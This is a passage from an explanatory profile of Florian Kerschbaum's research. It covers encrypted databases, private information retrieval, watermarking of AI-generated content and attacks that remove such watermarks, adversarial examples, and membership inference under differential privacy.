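Maffei, Reinert and Schröder raised a second, mathematical objection in *On the Security of Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption*. They found the new security definition imprecise and, on its natural reading, impossible to meet. A column of 30, 30 and a column of 10, 20 can both produce ciphertexts in rising order, so the definition requires that an attacker cannot tell them apart. But the coin flip sometimes gives the second 30 a lower ciphertext than the first, and an attacker who sees falling ciphertexts knows that the column cannot be 10, 20. Maffei and colleagues showed that any scheme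 meeting the definition, read this way, would also have to hide the order, which would defeat its purpose.

They repaired the definition by making the order an explicit input to the encryption and proved that a slightly adapted version of Kerschbaum's scheme meets it. This fixes the theory but does not reduce what Grubbs and colleagues could recover. More recently, Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Frequency-revealing attacks against Frequency-hiding Order-preserving Encryption*, reported vulnerabilities in all existing schemes of this type.

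### An answer to stolen copies

In 2016 Kerschbaum gave two keynotes entitled "On Leaking Encryption", one at an IEEE workshop on cloud security and the other at a conference on data security and privacy. He and Anselme Tueno of SAP then published a technical reply, *An Efficiently Searchable Encrypted Data Structure for Range Queries* (2017). In it they called such attacks "crucially important" for understanding what security definitions mean, and acknowledged that the 2015 scheme leaks part of the order in which records arrived. In the example above, 64 is the middle of the whole range, so that record must have come first.

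Their new scheme encrypts each value with ordinary randomised encryption and keeps the entries in sorted order, but starts the list at a secret point. With a shift of two places, 30, 30, 40, 50 becomes 40, 50, 30, 30. Someone who copies the list sees four unrelated ciphertexts and does not know which is the lowest. The Michaels could be anywhere, so their expected position no longer helps. The database can still compare positions, but the search has to allow for ranges that wrap from the end of the list to its beginning. In a test with a million entries, this added about 10 milliseconds to a search.

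Kerschbaum and Tueno proved that attackers who steal a single copy of the database learn nothing they did not already know, even if they chose all the values themselves. They defended this focus on a single theft by citing recent break-ins, in which hackers had copied as much as they could in a short time. A single theft is a good model of what a hacker does but a weaker model of what the cloud provider could do, because the provider can watch searches for years. An ordinary range search never runs from the highest value back to the lowest, so the provider could eventually work out where the list starts by finding a gap that no search crosses. Kerschbaum and Tueno did not rule out such longer attacks in the future.

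### Searches, joins and protected hardware

Florian Hahn, an SAP researcher who received his doctorate from Karlsruhe in 2018, worked with Kerschbaum on searchable encryption. The University of Waterloo credits Kerschbaum as the first to use the information that searchable encryption leaks to make it faster. Since a search already shows the provider which records match, the provider can save that result and use it to narrow later searches. For example, if a customer has searched for salaries from 30 to 40, a later search from 32 to 35 only has to test the records found the first time.

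Hahn and Kerschbaum applied this approach to range searches in 2016. As more searches are run, they become faster, but the stored data becomes less secure. In their 2017 comparison, Kerschbaum and Tueno rated the scheme as fast only on average over many searches, and as secure against someone who steals a copy of the data only until the first search.

Joins are harder to protect because the provider has to recognise equal values in two tables. CryptDB, an influential encrypted database from 2011, left both columns under the same key after a join. The provider could then compare every row of one table with every row of the other, even if the customer needed only a few. Hahn and Kerschbaum worked on joins with "fine granular security", which aim to let the provider match only the rows that a query selects. Waterloo describes a trade-off between leakage, speed and the number of messages that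 the customer and the provider must exchange.

Benny Fuhry, another SAP researcher, worked with Kerschbaum on a different solution, which uses Intel's SGX technology. SGX provides protected areas inside the processor, called enclaves, whose contents even the operating system cannot read. The provider stores encrypted data, and the enclave decrypts what it needs and makes the comparisons. In *HardIDX*, Fuhry, Hahn and colleagues (2017) used this method to build a database index that answers searches within a few milliseconds. They proved that the index leaks no more than the best searchable encryption, but it still leaks some information, and customers also have to trust Intel's hardware.

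In 2017, Kerschbaum gave two keynotes on building applications with SGX. *EncDBDB* (2020), also a project with Fuhry, extended the use of enclaves from an index to a compressed in-memory database. Fuhry received his doctorate from Mannheim in 2021.

### What reached customers

SAP eventually sold a database with encrypted columns. HANA 2.0 SPS 03 introduced client-side encryption, as dvankempen, an SAP product expert, explained on the company's blog. Only the customer's software has access to the key, so nobody with access to the server alone can decrypt the columns. The feature is fairly limited. According to SAP's *Common Errors Caused By Limitations of HANA Client-Side Data Encryption*, the database rejects queries that group records by an encrypted column, such as a count of employees at each salary.

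SAP does not connect this feature with Kerschbaum's research in either place. There is also some evidence against early use of his order-preserving schemes. Grubbs and colleagues wrote that only schemes without stored client data were in practical use at the time, which excludes both of the Kerschbaum schemes they attacked. They considered the stored data an obstacle because it makes a system harder to extend to many users. Waterloo also names Microsoft as an adopter, but in 2015 Naveed and colleagues described Microsoft's Always Encrypted as using deterministic encryption, not order-preserving encryption.

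The public record does not show that frequency-hiding encryption, Kerschbaum's best-documented database invention, ever reached a product. He writes on his web page that his work "is used in several business applications", and the CS-Can/Info-Can citation contains a similar claim. Both claims may well be true, since he worked on many other schemes and a company can adopt a method without advertising it.

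### Fetching a record in secret

Kerschbaum has also recently worked on a related problem, in which the server may read the data but the user's query should stay hidden from it. For example, a browser might check whether a password appears in a list of stolen ones without revealing the password to the server. The simplest solution is to download the whole list, but this is impractical if the list is large, and private information retrieval keeps the query hidden without the download.

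Suppose a server holds the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the user wants the third. The user sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each number by the matching ciphertext and adds the results, which gives an encryption of 30. The server treats all four numbers alike, so it does not learn which one the user wanted. But it has to process the entire database for one answer.

SimplePIR, an existing protocol, can process 10 gigabytes per second, but for a 1-gigabyte database each user has to store 128 megabytes of auxiliary data and update it whenever the database changes. *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) removes this burden using Paillier encryption, the scheme from Kerschbaum's benchmarking system. SimplePIR's ciphertexts consist of a long list of numbers, most of which cancel out during decryption. That step needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers,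 so the server can perform it under Paillier encryption with an encrypted copy of the user's key. The user then receives one short ciphertext of 768 bytes instead of one of 6.8 kilobytes.

Paillier operations are slow, so ZipPIR does them beforehand, while the server is idle. The user stores only a key and sends about 400 bytes during this preparation. When a query arrives, the server processes a 1-gigabyte database in about a third of a second, or 3 gigabytes per second. Mahdavi and colleagues report that this is up to 10 times as fast as protocols that rely on stored user keys, and up to 2.2 times as fast as HintlessPIR and YPIR, two protocols that also spare users the storage. They call the speed comparable to SimplePIR's, but their own figure for SimplePIR is 10 gigabytes per second, more than three times as fast.

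ZipPIR also moves some of the storage to the server, which must keep about 120 kilobytes per user for a 1-gigabyte database. For a million users, that would be 120 gigabytes. Each query uses up the prepared data, so the server needs enough idle time to replace it before the same user sends another query.

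## Watermarks and privacy in machine learning

At Waterloo, Kerschbaum turned increasingly to machine learning. In April 2020 the university named model stealing and membership inference as his next problems, and wrote that researchers had barely investigated the security and privacy of machine learning. Model stealing means copying a model without permission, for example by querying it many times and training a second model on the answers. Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Kerschbaum knew a similar problem from encrypted databases, where an observer can also learn more from the system's normal operation than its owner intended.

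A watermark is a hidden signal that the holder of a secret key can recognise later. It can help an owner prove that someone has stolen a model. For example, an owner might train an image classifier to give particular wrong answers to a few secret pictures. If a rival's classifier gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy. A watermark in generated content shows where the content came from. The provider of an image generator can hide a signal in every picture, so that a news agency or social media platform can recognise the picture as AI output.

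Kerschbaum has worked on both watermarks and privacy in machine learning. In 2022 he, his doctoral student Nils Lukas and two colleagues showed that attackers could defeat ownership watermarks in image classifiers. He started working on marking content much earlier.

### A text watermark from 2001

As a student at Purdue, Kerschbaum co-wrote *Natural Language Watermarking* (2001) with Atallah, Raskin and four others. The paper is about hiding a watermark in the grammar of a text. Older text watermarks altered the appearance of lines, words or characters, according to a later survey by Topkara, Taskiran and Delp with the same main title. Retyping a text removes that kind of watermark, but not one hidden in the grammar.

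The Purdue method uses a secret key, based on a large prime number, to select sentences and restructure them without changing their meaning. In an example from *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (Purdue News, 2001), "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" becomes "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity". In a simplified version, the first form could stand for 0 and the second for 1, and a few dozen such sentences would spell out a message. Swapping synonyms does not affect the mark. Changing a sentence's meaning might, but the risk is lower in a long text, where most sentences carry no part of the message.

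In 2025 the University of Waterloo wrote that Kerschbaum "pioneered" text watermarks that identify AI-generated content. If this refers to the 2001 paper, it is too generous, because he was a junior member of a pioneering team. Purdue News credits the method to Atallah and a second professor, Victor Raskin, and does not mention Kerschbaum. His position as fifth author is little evidence of how much he contributed, because the five names after the professors are in alphabetical order. He is not an author of the next paper by Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* (2002). The professors wanted to protect sensitive documents and detect tampering, and watermarks were used to identify AI text only later.

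### Detection and robustness

Suppose an image generator hides the same 48 bits (zeros and ones) in every picture. The detector uses the secret key to read 48 bits from a picture and compares them with the hidden message. The bits read from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips, so about 24 match by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, an unmarked picture passes about 3 times in 10 million. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of image watermarks, uses the same coin-flip model to set its thresholds.

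This low false-alarm rate doesn't measure robustness, because it covers only pictures that never had a watermark. A watermark is robust if nobody can remove it without clearly damaging the content, even if they know the method. If someone alters a marked picture so that the detector misreads 8 of the 48 bits, only 40 match and the picture passes as unmarked, but the false-alarm rate is still 3 in 10 million.

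In 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would invest in watermarking. In the University of Waterloo's *The promise of watermarking AI content*, Kerschbaum described a watermark as a message that nobody can remove without removing the content. He added that the scientific foundations were still uncertain and that malicious users might find a way to remove watermarks. In the university's *Q and A with the experts*, he also said that a watermark has to be both accessible and reliable to be useful for safety.

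That year he tested the promise with Lukas and two other students, Abdulrahman Diaa and Lucas Fenaux. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023), they examined five watermarks for Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. Three were defaults in its software and two were recent research proposals. Ordinary edits such as blurring, cropping and compression could not remove the marks without damaging the picture. The team then tried attacks adapted to each watermark, assuming an attacker who knew how it worked but did not have the secret key.

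The attacks defeated all five watermarks without visibly reducing picture quality. When set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector recognised at most 6.3% of the altered pictures. For one watermark it recognised 0.8%, no more than it would flag among unmarked pictures. Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The designers of these watermarks had tested them against a limited set of known edits, which showed little about how the watermarks would hold up against an opponent who had studied the method. Lukas and colleagues argued that anyone who claims robustness should either prove it or test against attackers who adapt. They also considered it a design flaw that the secret key seemed to make little difference to the outcome.

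The study's attack required a description of the watermark and a similar, though weaker, image generator. A company can prevent such attacks by keeping its method secret, but only until the details leak. The study also tested one of the five watermarks in a slightly altered form, because retraining the generator to include the original would have cost too much.

### Where robustness stands now

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit for watermarks that hide a secret string of bits. If an attacker can change more than half of the bits, choosing each change independently, no detector can reliably recognise the result and also avoid false alarms. In the 48-bit example, an attacker who replaces every bit with a coin flip changes about 24 of them, leaving a string that looks exactly like the random one from an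 unmarked picture. The researchers also constructed schemes that detect the tampering when fewer than half of the bits are changed.

They also found a case in which the limit matters in practice. A single routine edit disturbed about half of the hidden values in an image watermark published in 2025 and erased the watermark, although the picture looked intact. They consider image watermarks more fragile than text watermarks, which usually take extensive rewriting to remove. In 2001 Atallah had called text much harder to watermark than images because it has fewer places to hide a signal. Both claims can be true, since Atallah was discussing how hard it is to insert a watermark, not how well it survives editing.

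The best evidence of progress comes from Abud and colleagues, who tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and processed more than 2.8 million pictures. No watermark withstood every attack, but some newer ones did much better than the classical kind. Two of the five watermarks from 2023 were classical. Many modern schemes tolerate moderate compression, blurring and small crops, especially if their designers trained them on such distortions, but rotating the picture by an odd angle still defeats many of them. Longer messages help only up to a point: a scheme with 1,024 bits was no more robust than some with far fewer.

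The hardest test was having another AI model redraw the picture, which largely removed watermarks added to a finished image. Watermarks that the generator builds in while creating the image survived much better, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. They also resisted attempts to cover them with a second watermark. However, only whoever runs the generator can add them, so they don't help with pictures from unmarked models. Abud and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on every watermark, and after the 2023 study, it would be rash to assume that the survivors could withstand an attacker who targets one of them.

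Some of Kerschbaum's colleagues at the CPI are more pessimistic. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025), they can remove any watermark from an AI image without knowing its design, or even whether the image has one. Francati and colleagues note that this attack, UnMarker, slightly degrades the image, but a robust watermark should be impossible to remove without clear damage.

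The University of Waterloo also credits Kerschbaum with watermarks "far more resilient to tampering" than existing ones. In 2023, he and Lukas published a watermark that can be added to an already trained generator. They tested it only on an older type of image generator, and it was not among the five watermarks they attacked that year. His work on breaking watermarks is easier to assess, and its main conclusion has held up well.

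### Whether to reveal a defence

In a July 2024 interview with Singh about catching deepfakes, Kerschbaum said that AI output is easy to detect if you know what to look for, but that a forger who learns about the detector can easily avoid it. This creates a dilemma, he said, because "you can quietly detect, but you can’t really tell that you have detected it". His answer was a robust detector, one that works even when the forger knows about it.

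He considered voices even easier to forge than images, because people have more practice at interpreting what they see. He estimated that a few seconds of someone's speech would be enough for a fairly reliable imitation.

He later returned to the question of what a defender loses by revealing a defence, this time for image classifiers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), a paper for a 2026 conference, examines tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. Christopher Srinivasa works at Borealis AI, RBC's research institute. The attacker has no access to the classifier and prepares the picture on a substitute model. The defender can use an ordinary classifier or one hardened against such attacks, and the attacker can choose either kind as the substitute.

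In tests with nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their substitute was of the same kind as the target. The error rates for one attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, show the pattern:

| Attacker's substitute | Errors by an ordinary classifier | Errors by a hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Hardened | 34.8% | 36.4% |

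A defender who reveals which classifier is in use should choose the hardened one. The attacker then prepares on a hardened substitute and causes a 36.4% error rate. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by using the ordinary classifier at random about 22% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure which substitute to use, and the expected error rate falls to 36.1%.

Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on the other data set. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, since revealing whether a model has a defence can weaken it. They suggest that defenders mix several defences and keep the choice secret.

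The calculation is sound, but it is weak evidence against transparency in general. The effects are small and concern one type of attack on image classifiers. The defender could also publish the policy without losing anything, because at odds of 22 to 78 the attacker causes 36.1% errors with either substitute. Only revealing which classifier is currently in use does harm.

The paper's second result, which may matter more, comes from attacks with hardened substitutes. Earlier tests of such attacks had used only ordinary ones. On the smaller data set, the best attack with an ordinary substitute added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of hardened classifiers, while the best attack with a hardened substitute added 17.2. As with the watermarks of 2023, researchers had overestimated a defence by testing it against an attacker who did not adapt.

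### Membership inference and differential privacy

Kerschbaum told Singh that companies need to balance using data with protecting people's privacy, and that he was "in the business of striking" that balance. He was talking about finance and manufacturing, the industries in his Ontario project, and said people expect much more privacy from a bank than from other organisations.

Membership inference shows why the balance is difficult in machine learning. If a hospital trains a model on heart patients' records, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person is a heart patient. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so in a simple attack, the attacker runs the person's record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below some threshold.

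The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. Let A be a training method, and let S and S′ be two data sets that differ in one record. For every set R of possible models, the method must satisfy

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with one data set as with the other. Training methods usually achieve this by limiting the influence of each record and adding random noise. Kerschbaum still works in this field, and his web page lists a 2026 paper with Steven Lee and Hao Wu on differentially private histograms, which are tables of counts such as the number of patients with each diagnosis.

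The definition limits how accurately any attacker can guess whether a record was in the training data. Suppose the odds are even before the attacker sees the model. With ε = 1, seeing the model can shift the odds to at most 2.72 to 1, so the attacker is right at most 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%, of the time. The limit is 52.5% with ε = 0.1 and almost 100% with ε = 10.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved this bound in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020), improving on an earlier one that allowed 82% at ε = 1. Thomas Humphries was Kerschbaum's master's student and is now his doctoral student. The paper's main point, however, is that the bound holds only if records inside and outside the training data are independent draws from the same population. Real data often violate this condition, for example when all the training records come from one hospital.

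Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but related records can reveal information about each other. Suppose a data set always contains either both twins in a pair or neither. Adding or removing the pair changes two records, so with ε = 1 the limit on the odds rises from e to e², or about 7.4 to 1, and an attacker could correctly guess whether the twins are included 88% of the time. In the extreme case that Humphries and colleagues describe, all n training records are identical and the limit is e^(nε). With 10,000 records and ε = 1, that limit is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

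They then ran existing attacks, which had no information about how the records were related, on six real data sets. In one test, the team split US census records into two dissimilar groups and trained an income-prediction model on 10,000 records from one group. At ε = 1 and above, the attacks distinguished the training records from the other group's records almost perfectly.

A second test varied the share of men in the training data, after removing gender from the records. With ε = 0.01, a model trained only on women was about as exposed as an unprotected model trained on equal numbers of men and women. If the records had been independent, ε = 0.01 would have limited the attacker's accuracy to 50.25%.

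The attacks also worked better when the data was split in ways that could occur in practice. The team trained models on heart patients from one of four hospitals and used patients from the other three as the people outside the training data. The attacks did significantly better than on shuffled data. The increase was smaller for a region of Texas hospitals, but considerable for two extracts from US census data that different researchers had prepared.

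Humphries and colleagues stress that their results do not mean differential privacy is broken, since it was never meant to hide what many records have in common. Their attacks also seem to have recognised groups more than individuals. When the training data contained only men, the main attack did worse than guessing because the model predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's. An attacker who can recognise one hospital's patients may still be unable to tell which of them were in the training data.

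This is a real danger if the hospital used all its patients, because recognising the group is then enough. The hospital might also miss the problem. In the gender test, the models were about as accurate on new records with the same imbalance as on the training data, so an owner with only such records would have seen no warning sign.
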